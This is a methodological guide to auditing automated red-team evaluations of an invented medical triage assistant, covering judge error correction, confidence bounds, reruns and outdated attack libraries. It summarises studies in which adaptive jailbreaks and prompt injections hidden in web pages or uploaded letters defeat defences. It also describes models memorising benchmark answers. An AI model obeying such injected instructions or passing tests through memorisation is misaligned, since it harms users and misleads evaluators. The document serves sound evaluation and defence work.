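A judge's catch rate is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet the reported success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of failures on the first system and 90% on the second, with false-alarm rates of 16% and 30%. A report that gave only the judge's overall accuracy would not show that its catch and false-alarm rates differ between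 the systems.

The choice of judge has changed results in real tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests in which a simple rule put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges produced success rates about 30% apart on the same models. A provider could have this problem whenever it updates the triage assistant, because a new language model may word its refusals differently. If the success rate drops from 1.2% to 0.8% after an update, the assistant may be safer, or the judge may be missing more failures.

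An assessor can correct the rate if someone has measured both kinds of error. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If the triage judge catches 60% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.2% of safe responses, the corrected rate is (1.2 − 0.2) ÷ (60 − 0.2), or about 1.7%. About two of the 12 reported successes would be false alarms. The other ten would be 60% of about 17 real failures, so the judge would have missed about seven.

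People have to measure the judge's error rates on a sample, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the confidence interval. Adapted to failures, their variance for the corrected rate is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/s + t² × c(1 − c)/b] ÷ (c − f)²

In this formula, p is the reported rate over n attempts and t is the corrected rate. The false-alarm rate, f, comes from s human-labelled safe responses, and the catch rate, c, comes from b human-labelled failures. Suppose reviewers labelled 500 safe responses and 100 failures. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval around the triage assistant's 1.7% runs from about 0.1% to 3.2%. Replacing the 1,000 attempts with the effective number of attempts, 333, widens the interval to between zero and 4.9%.

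*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, shows how to account for both related attempts and the judge's errors without estimating the correlation. In each round of this method, an analyst of the triage test would draw 200 goals at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all five attempts at each goal together. They would then draw a new catch rate and false-alarm rate from the range that the human labels allow, and apply the correction. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results would form the interval.

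Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the mix of failures and safe responses changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, doubts that evaluators can assume this. When Fiedler corrected the scores of two models with error rates measured on only one of them, the corrected scores in one comparison on biology questions ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. Mistakes in the error rates distort the result most when the catch rate is close to the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a small number. A provider should therefore measure its judge's error rates on responses from version 3.1 rather than borrow them from the tool's vendor or from version 3.0.

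When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the corrected success rate. If the triage judge raised no false alarms, the corrected rate would be 2.0%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, it would be 0.7%, and at 1.2%, false alarms alone could explain all 12 successes. The simplest remedy is for a person to read the 12 conversations and remove any false alarms.

Missed failures are harder to find by reading. If the judge missed seven among the other 988 attempts, a reviewer who read 300 of them at random would expect to find only about two. A provider can measure the judge's catch rate more efficiently on confirmed failures, including those from the copy with planted weaknesses, as long as they resemble the real product's failures.

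### How accurate AI judges are

Recent studies differ on how often judges err and which kind of error is more common. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested recent models from four companies, using a judge that combined three scores from GPT-5.4 mini. People labelled 600 of the responses and agreed with the judge on 89%, but the judge missed almost a quarter of the real failures. It did worst on biology, where it missed a third.

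Other judges err towards false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025) tested models that process audio, and its judge raised 43 false alarms and missed three failures. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested AI agents on data from sources that included a medical practice. When the agents could use memories of earlier tasks, the judge raised 112 false alarms and missed two failures. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), by contrast, the false-alarm and miss rates were both about 13%.

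| Study | Responses that people checked | Real failures the judge caught | Safe responses it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 600 | 76.4% | 2.3% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 98.4% | 13.7% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, agents without memory | 855 | 95% | 4.5% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | about 87% | about 13% |

Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 2.3%, would be too high for the triage test. A judge with that rate would raise about 23 false alarms in 1,000 safe responses, nearly twice the number of successes in the report.

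The judge's measured error rates also depend on which responses researchers check. For the two models that failed most often, Timm and colleagues checked equal numbers of responses that the judge had flagged and responses it had passed. In a run where the judge passes most responses, its misses would make up a larger share of the real failures, so its catch rate would probably be lower than 76%. Its false-alarm rate would probably be lower too.

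Studies also calculate error rates in different ways. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, but divides both by all 270 responses. Dividing the ten false alarms by the number of safe responses, and the 26 misses by the number of real failures, gives rates of about 13%. An assessor who put 3.7% into the correction formula would get the wrong answer. Reports should therefore give the four raw counts: failures caught, failures missed, false alarms, and safe responses correctly passed.

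*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion. People labelled 6,642 responses that one AI judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other judges did little better than guessing on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Since all the responses had already triggered one judge, they were probably harder to classify than average, and the study can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed. But the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a second AI judge is a weak check on the first.

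False alarms distort the success rate most when testers count a goal as achieved after any one success. If a judge wrongly flags 0.2% of safe responses at random and testers make 392 attempts at each goal, a system that never fails will appear to fail on about 54% of goals. When a report uses this kind of rate, a person should confirm at least one success for each goal counted as achieved.

A judge's verdicts can depend on the wording of its instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning and had judges reassess the same records of AI agents' actions. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that change when a judge repeats an identical task. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the share would probably be smaller in an ordinary run, but even 1% would matter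 when the success rate is 1.2%. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess, which suggests that a better judge can help. The researchers propose that evaluators publish a "Judge Card" with the results of such tests, the model version and the settings.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by NAAIMES, an international network of governments, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance excludes red-teaming, but this check seems at least as important there, because attacks often produce odd responses that may be new to an automated judge.

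### What a clean run rules out

Suppose the new run on version 3.1 produces no successes. If the true success rate is p, the probability of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 3/n. For 1,000 independent attempts, the bound is 0.3%.

With an effective sample size of 333, the bound rises to 0.9%. But an assessor can't estimate the correlation within goals from a run without successes. The cautious choice is to count each of the 200 goals once, which gives a bound of 1.5%.

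That is too high to support the claim the provider wants to make, that attackers obtained another patient's record on no more than 1% of goals. To extend this claim to similar goals, the provider would need to test about 300 different goals involving patient records without any attack succeeding. The original test had only 200 goals, covering every type of harm.

A judge that misses failures raises the bound further. If the judge catches 60% of them, the assessor should divide the bound by 0.6, which turns 0.3% into 0.5% and 1.5% into 2.5%. If nobody has measured the catch rate, the assessor can't set a bound, because a judge that never flags anything would also report zero failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the judge reported no failures. The correction formula failed, and only independent human labels could have put a bound on the true rate.

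The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. The calculation treats the 1,000 attempts as a random sample of the attacks that this tool could generate with these settings. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 other attacks, on Gemini 3.1 Pro, by randomly combining techniques from a known pool. Of these, 18 worked on at least 75% of the goals in some area of harm, a rate of 1.8% with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 2.8%. When an expert chose the combinations from the same pool, 231 of 500 worked, or 46%. The interval was a sound estimate for random combinations, but it didn't indicate how often a skilled attacker could succeed.

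Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood all 1,500 attacks by this measure. Timm and colleagues reported a minimum cost for finding a working attack on them and warned that the result doesn't guarantee security. More attempts with the same tool would raise that minimum and lower 3/n, but they can't reveal a weakness the tool can't find.

### The figures a report must give

With the figures in this table, an assessor can redo the calculations. The values are invented, like the rest of the triage example.

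| What the report must give | Triage example | What the assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The full list of goals and how the provider chose them | 200 goals from the risk file | Check that each goal represents a real harm |
| Attempts per goal, and whether the tool stops after a success | Five, without stopping early | Calculate the rate per attempt and per goal |
| Attempts that never took place | 180 refusals by the attacker model | Remove them from the total |
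| Successes for each goal | 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 on five goals, none on the others | Estimate the correlation and the effective sample size |
| The success criterion, and the judge's instructions, version and settings | Full text and a dated model name | Check what the judge counted as a success |
| The four counts from a human check of the judge, and how reviewers chose the responses | 60 failures caught, 40 missed, 1 false alarm, 499 safe responses passed | Correct the rate and calculate its interval |
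| The limit, its date, and whether it applies to the measured rate or the upper end of the interval | 2% of attempts, set before the test, for the upper end | Decide whether the product passed |

After excluding the 180 refusals and correcting for the judge's errors, the assessor gets a success rate of 2.1%. The interval, which allows for repeated attempts at the same goals, has an upper end of about 6%, three times the limit. The assessor therefore asks the provider to add several hundred goals to the new run and to have people check the judge's ratings of responses from version 3.1.

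## Repeat the test

The triage provider runs its tool again, against version 3.1 and with 600 attack goals. The attacker model achieves 15 of them, or 2.5%, and people confirm that all 15 are real failures. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the triage example.) The assessor can calculate a confidence interval for that rate, but the interval is valid only if nothing affected the whole run at once, such as an overloaded server or a wrong setting. Somebody has to repeat the test to find out whether the result is reproducible.

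### Four ways to repeat a test

An assessor can repeat part of the test or all of it. The table starts with the cheapest option.

| Check | What the assessor repeats | What it can reveal | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-judging | The verdicts on the stored conversations | A judge that contradicts itself or another judge | Anything wrong with the attacks or the target system |
| Replaying | The stored attack messages, sent to the target system again | Failures that don't recur, or a system that has changed since the test | Weaknesses that the first run didn't find |
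| Rerunning | The whole run, with the same tool and configuration | How much the result depended on luck | Weaknesses that the tool can't find, and mistakes in its configuration |
| Independent testing | Only the claim; another laboratory chooses its own goals, tool and judge | Mistakes built into the provider's method | The reason for any difference, unless the laboratories share their logs |

It makes sense to check the judge before rerunning the tool, because a rerun with an unreliable judge would waste an afternoon. Replaying works best for single-message attacks. In a longer conversation, the target system may answer the first message differently, and the stored second message may then make no sense.

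Grading the same responses again without rerunning the attack can make a test look more repeatable than it is. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares which goals succeeded in three runs of the same automated attack on the same undefended model. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62, where 1 means two runs succeeded on exactly the same goals and 0 means their successes were unrelated. When the researchers graded identical responses twice, the correlation was 0.93, so most of the variation between runs came from the attack rather than the judge.

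The judge still matters when successes are rare. Between 1% and 8% of the verdicts changed when they were regraded. The triage run made five attempts at each of its 600 goals, which gives 3,000 verdicts. Even a 1% change would be 30 verdicts, twice the number of goals achieved.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that two judges can report the same success rate while disagreeing about individual responses, so the assessor has to compare their verdicts on each response. The paper also recommends checking whether verdicts change when only the formatting of a response changes, and using one judge to guide the attack and another for the final count. An attacker model that gets feedback from a judge may learn to produce whatever that judge counts as a success.

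### Why the same message can get different replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should produce the same reply every time.

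Repeating a test does not always give the same result. *The Instability of Safety* found that models switched between refusing and complying at a rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% even at temperature 0.

Some of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model giving "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" was narrowly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, the rest of the reply can diverge, because the model bases each new word on the earlier ones.

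Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One model's score on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across those combinations. More precise arithmetic almost eliminated the variation.

Batch size matters because a supplier's servers process many customers' requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the same request is processed in a different batch. The triage assistant's reply to a patient could therefore depend on how many other people are using the supplier's model at the time, which neither the provider nor the assessor controls.

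Engineers who run the model themselves can prevent its outputs from varying between repeated tests. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab made a small model's calculations independent of batch size and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs. The change reduced throughput by about 61.5%, which might be acceptable for a test but probably not for a busy product.

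Replies can also change because the supplier has changed something without saying so. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the success rate of one set of stored attacks on GPT models fell to about 5% in June 2024, after the researchers had released the attacks, probably because of safety patches. Randomness in some other hosted models moved success rates by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A large drop on replay is therefore a reason to suspect that the system has changed.

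The change may also be a fault. NAAIMES warns that a supplier may serve a degraded model, for example one with over-compressed parameters or the wrong conversation format. It recommends running a small sample first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores.

### The finding should recur, not the transcript

Adaptive tools magnify small differences between runs. The attacker model bases its second message on the target's first reply, so one changed word in that reply can change the rest of the conversation. The tool can also drop a technique that was about to work because a single verdict changed. Some tools, such as Microsoft's CART, choose partly at random what to test next. Saving the random seed, the number that fixes the tool's own random choices, won't reproduce the run if the target replies differently.

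An assessor should therefore expect a rerun to reproduce the finding within a stated margin, and accept that the conversations may differ. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, similarly defines reproducibility as obtaining "consistent evaluation results" from the same data, methods, code and conditions. A rerun that reproduced the transcript exactly would help to show that the logs are genuine, but it would also miss any weakness that the first run missed by bad luck.

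Computer security research offers some evidence about which parts of a result recur when a test is repeated. *MobileCybench* (2026) gave AI agents two independent attempts in each set-up to find vulnerabilities in mobile apps. When the agents had only the app's installation file, both attempts succeeded in 25 set-ups and only one succeeded in 11 others. When both attempts succeeded, the agents almost always exploited the same vulnerability both times.

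In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They succeeded on 56 in the first run and 52 in the second, but they reproduced 11 flaws only in the first run and 7 only in the second. Either run alone would give a provider a fairly good estimate of the success rate but an incomplete list of flaws to fix.

Even the totals can vary enough between identical runs to affect a decision. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten identical evaluations of each of 12 coding agents. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Success rates near 2% should vary less than that, but the spread is another reason to require all the test reports, as Annex IV does.

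### What 400 attacks on one server showed

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) studied AI models as penetration testers, which look for weaknesses by trying to break into a system. Four models each attacked a server 100 times. The server had three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop with a flawed database search, a login with an easy password, and a file store open to anyone. Each model received the same instructions, which described the work as an authorised security test, and had up to 25 turns to issue commands and read the results.

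| Attacker model | Runs that broke all three services, out of 100 | Different sequences of attack stages | Most common reason for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | Giving up early (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | Overloaded supplier (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | Running out of turns (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 | Declaring the job finished too soon (52 runs) |

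GPT-4o-mini broke all three services in 56 runs, each with a different sequence of stages. An assessor who required matching transcripts would have called these runs inconsistent, although they all reached the same result. But a single run had a 44% chance of leaving at least one service unbroken.

These are older models, and the target was an ordinary server with easy weaknesses, so the success rates don't indicate how often a current attacker would break a triage assistant. Erdem also found that Claude ran at temperature 1.0 while the others ran at 0.3, because the software never sent Claude's supplier a temperature setting. Claude's count of 28 sequences is therefore not comparable with the other counts.

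The study's most useful lesson for an assessor comes from a mistake in an early draft, which reported that Claude had refused to continue in 42% of its runs. Erdem read the logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals were the same error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which Erdem's software had recorded as refusals. The errors arrived in about half a second, while Claude's real replies took 2.2 to 5 seconds. The errors also cut 39 runs short.

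Erdem's counts imply that 58 of Claude's runs had no such error, and Claude broke all three services in every one. The 61% therefore largely reflects how busy Anthropic's servers were. The errors also became more frequent during the night, and Claude broke into the web shop in 84% of the first 50 runs but only 54% of the second 50. Repeating the test on a quieter night, with the same model and target, would probably have produced a much higher rate.

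Counting outages as failed attacks in a red-team report would make a product look safer. An assessor can check for this by looking for clusters of very fast, identical responses.

Earlier runs can also affect later ones. One of Erdem's attack programs kept results from earlier runs, and 398 of the 400 runs reused them. This affected only the speed, but a triage assistant that remembers earlier conversations might behave differently on the second run. The tester should restore the system and the tool to their starting state before each run.

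### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have been comparing their tests since 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now known as NAAIMES. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public question sets.

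On school mathematics, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's score was 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The institutes then shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to the response length limit and to how their software extracted the final answer. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On reading comprehension, the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions. The UK scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US, which had spent the most time improving its instructions, 82.7. Nobody had made a mistake this time. An assessor who receives two conflicting red-team results needs to know whether a software fault or a difference in method caused the conflict, because a fault needs correcting, while a difference in method may mean that one laboratory attacked more skilfully.

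The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise, which tested AI agents. In one part, Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and the other institutes helped label the results, so this part compared judges more than laboratories. Depending on the language, one AI judge's judgments differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's differed on 23% to 41%.

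The cybersecurity part came closer to a comparison between laboratories. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia first agreed on a baseline that used the same tasks, tools, temperature and two open models, with ten attempts per task. Each then changed one setting at a time. In one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 tasks on only some attempts, and the other model solved 39 on only some attempts. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

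Accredited laboratories face a stricter version of this. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to compare their results with other laboratories' where possible, usually through proficiency tests. An organiser sends every laboratory the same material, such as water containing a known amount of lead. The laboratories measure it without consulting each other, and the organiser scores each result:

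z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) ÷ expected spread between competent laboratories

A score between −2 and 2 is normally acceptable. A laboratory that scores above 3 or below −3 must find out what went wrong. If the organiser of the mathematics test had accepted 96.4% as the correct value and expected a spread of 1 percentage point (a figure invented for this example), Singapore's first result would have scored −6.5.

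The institutes' exercises had no accepted value, their experts met every week during the first one, and no institute could fail. This suited the purpose of improving methods, but it means that taking part doesn't show that a laboratory is competent, whereas passing a proficiency test would. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will next work on guidance for testing agents.

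Automated red-teaming appears to have no established proficiency test, but an organiser could create one by planting weaknesses in an invented medical assistant, sending each laboratory an identical copy, and counting how many of the weaknesses it finds. The assistant should run on an open model, because a rented one could change between one laboratory's test and the next. The organiser would also need to plant new weaknesses each round so that laboratories couldn't prepare for the old ones.

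### How many reruns are enough

No standard prescribes a number of reruns for an automated red-team test, so the following are rules of thumb.

For a clean report, the number depends on how often the tool finds a weakness of the relevant kind in a single run. If that share is q, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it at least once is:

runs = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − q), rounded up

| Chance of finding the weakness in one run | Runs needed |
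|---|---|
| 88% | 2 |
| 65% | 3 |
| 42% | 6 |
| 24% | 11 |

The last three percentages come from Zhou and colleagues' comparison of four tools, where the figures for the harder scenarios were 42% and 24%. Three runs therefore look like a sensible minimum, and six are better for a finished product. The assessor should also repeat the run on the copy with planted weaknesses. If the tool misses the same weaknesses every time, more runs won't help and the provider needs a different tool.

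When the first run does find failures, the assessor can compare it with a second run goal by goal. Suppose the triage provider's second run achieves 20 goals, 10 of which the first run also achieved. That leaves 5 goals achieved only in the first run and 10 only in the second. Chance can explain the difference between these two counts if it is smaller than about twice the square root of their sum. Here the difference is 5, and twice the square root of 15 is 7.7, so there is no reason for concern. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the counts were 11 and 7, and the difference of 4 was also well within the limit of 8.5.

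If the second triage run had instead achieved 35 goals, including the same 10, the counts would be 5 and 25. The difference of 20 would exceed the limit of 11, so the assessor should look for a cause, starting with the model identifiers and error messages.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many goals the tool could achieve in total, which is the product of the two runs' totals divided by the number they share. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the first two runs succeeded on 56 and 52 flaws, with 45 in common, which gives an estimate of about 65. *Patch-to-PoC* then kept retrying the flaws that had failed in both runs, and the total stopped at 64. The method tends to underestimate the total when some goals are much harder than others.

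For the triage assistant, the estimate is 15 × 20 ÷ 10, or 30 goals, but the two runs have found only 25. The assessor therefore asks for more runs and stops when a complete run adds no more than one new goal. The third run adds three and the fourth adds one, for a total of 29. The provider has to investigate all 29. It should compare the average of the four runs, rather than their total, with any limit set for a single run, because four runs give the attacker four times as many attempts.

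Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. That makes sense when each run produces only one result, since even 30 runs leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. A triage run covers 600 separate goals, so a few of them provide much more information than 30 single-result runs.

The assessor can replay each of the first run's 15 successful attacks five times. An attack that works about half the time will fail all five replays only about 3% of the time, so the assessor should suspect a change in the system if three or more of the 15 fail all five replays.

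If an independent laboratory repeats the test, the assessor can compare the difference between the two rates with their combined margin, which is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Suppose the second laboratory achieves 21 of its own 300 goals, or 7%, with a margin of 2.9 points, and the provider's first run gave 2.5% with a margin of about 1.2. The difference of 4.5 points exceeds the combined margin of 3.1, so the laboratories should exchange logs and look for the reason. The second laboratory may have chosen better attacks. Whatever the reason, its confirmed failures count, even if the provider's tool can't reproduce them.

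### What to record and who should see it

None of these checks is possible without good records. Besides the details of the product, the tool and the results, the provider should keep the following for every run:

- every message to and from the target system, in order and with times, including any actions the system took
- everything the judge received and its full response
- the model identifiers that suppliers returned, and where each model ran
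- the exact version of the testing code, all settings and any random seeds
- the data and memory the system held at the start
- errors, delays and retries, recorded separately from refusals
- the purpose of the run, such as debugging, a trial or the final test

The last item makes it harder to relabel a bad result as a trial afterwards. NAAIMES recommends tagging logs this way and keeping the judge's logs as well as the target's. Paskov and colleagues add that evaluators should securely share the outputs of any step that nobody can reproduce. Nearly every response from a rented model is an output of this kind.

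One objection is that these records contain working attacks. Canada's AI safety institute says in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government web post, that publishing everything about such a test would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Published tests can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well on them without being any safer.

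Others can repeat a test even if the provider doesn't publish it. The institute proposes giving the public a general description and the results, while trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers would receive sensitive details under suitable controls. Developers would receive enough detail to fix the weaknesses. A notified body would naturally be one of the trusted bodies, and it can use a contract to require a second laboratory to keep the details confidential.

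Under controlled access, outside researchers can't check the result and have to rely on the people who can. The logs could also leak. The provider can reduce this risk by keeping them on its own computers and letting the assessor work there, but then the assessor needs assurance that nobody has edited them. If the provider sends the notified body a hash of the complete logs on the day of the test, the assessor can later confirm that the files are the same ones without the attacks leaving the provider's computers.

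## Check whether the attacks are out of date

All four of the triage provider's runs on version 3.1 used the same attack library, dated May 2026. (The date is invented, like the rest of the triage example.) The reruns gave the assessor a good idea of how much luck affected the result, but none of them included attacks developed since May. Even a current library becomes less informative once developers have had time to prepare for it.

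### Three ways a test wears out

Attackers keep inventing methods that older tests lack. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected malicious instructions that a browser agent (an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user) met on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They had to add new types of attack to the benchmark's earlier classification, including fake policy updates and fake verification requests, because these turned up so often. When a product is tested with an old attack library, its attack success rate stays low, or even falls, while real attackers succeed more often. Detecting this requires other evidence, such as incident reports or a run with a newer library.

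Published attacks can also end up in the web text that AI companies train their models on. The model may then refuse those exact messages but comply with a rewording. To check for this, an assessor can give the model the first half of a stored attack and ask for the rest. If the model completes a long passage word for word, it was almost certainly trained on that attack, but failing to complete it doesn't rule this out.

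Finally, developers tune the product until it passes. They needn't be dishonest to do this, since a conscientious engineer would also fix every failure on a list. It becomes a problem when a fix blocks the wording of an attack but leaves the weakness in place. One symptom is that the product starts refusing harmless questions because its filters have become too broad.

Leaks and tuning both produce a gap in success rates between attacks the developer could have seen and attacks that were held back. For a fair comparison, the tester should write all the attacks first and then choose at random which to hold back, because otherwise the held-back ones may be harder. If a gap appears, the tester can switch off the filters on a test copy and run both sets again. If the gap disappears, the provider probably tuned the filters. If it remains, the cause is more likely the model or its instructions.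 However, held-back attacks won't reveal missing attack methods if they are as old as the public ones.

### A worn-out coding test

The best-documented example comes from outside security. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, which AI companies had used since August 2024 to measure their models' coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February.

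The problems and their solutions were public, and every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of them from memory. One of OpenAI's models had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a detail that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the detail from the software's release notes.

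The test was also flawed. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. If no model could fairly solve those 82, the highest legitimate score was about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it didn't stay useful for long either. According to OpenAI's later article *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' score on the benchmark's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Better models probably account for much of the rise, but a test that had been hard was close to useless for comparing the best models within months.

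A leaked attack list makes a product look better than it is by lowering the attack success rate, just as a leaked coding test does by raising a model's score.

### The same defences under fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is the same for every product, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defences of the product under test. Several groups have tried both kinds on the same defences. They mostly studied jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a patient's uploaded letter.

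In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. Some methods used the model's internal calculations, some trained an attacker model by trial and error, and some searched through variations of a message. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't merely fooled the judge.

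Three of the 12 defences involved training the model on examples of attacks, which is roughly what a provider does when it uses last year's red-team report to improve this year's product. This often works less well than hoped, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) suggests that the training is brittle when its examples cover too few attack strategies.

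Chen and colleagues tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. They first replayed malicious instructions from their collection unchanged. When an attack failed, a program examined what the agent had done, rewrote the instructions and tried again, up to 64 times.

| Study | Target | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
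| Chen and colleagues | Seven browser agents | 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks | 30.66% to 95.41% of tasks |
| *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* | The strongest defences against fixed attacks, on a small open model | Low | Up to 50.0% |

These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the benefit of adapting, because an adaptive attacker usually also gets more attempts. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, which few people attacking a triage assistant will have. But the gaps are so large that a low success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence of security.

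The newest models resist attacks better, but the pattern remains. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed templates almost never worked on either model. Its strongest adaptive method succeeded in about 5% to 9% of attempts on those two models and Fable 5.1. A much simpler method, a single persuasive message with no feedback, succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 but 7.63% on Fable 5.1. A provider that had dropped this method after testing Fable 5 would have missed an important weakness in the later model. Removing methods from an attack list because they no longer work is therefore risky.

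Adaptive tests can also be too short. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Gemini 4 Argon both to attack and to defend. The defending model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker was allowed 150 queries, but only 66% at the full budget. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attacks ran for 500 rounds, and the strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds before collapsing. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have reported that these defences held. A red-team report should therefore give the attempt number of each successful attack. If attacks were still succeeding near the end, the tester stopped too early.

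One defence in the 500-round study, a filter that checked the model's output, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, so adaptive attackers don't always win. The provider of a medical product could similarly use ordinary software to block any reply that contains another patient's details.

An adaptive tool can do worse than a fixed list. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a tool that sometimes scored below a simple fixed attack, usually against defences that were already weak. The tool had to invent new wording and couldn't reuse an old attack that already worked. Its developers warn that a low score from the tool doesn't guarantee that the defence is robust. It makes sense to run both kinds of attack and judge the product by whichever does better.

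### China's test banks

China has built its regulation of generative AI around lists of test questions. Rules from July 2023 require providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. According to the regulatory news service MLex, 748 services completed national filing between April 2024 and the end of 2025.

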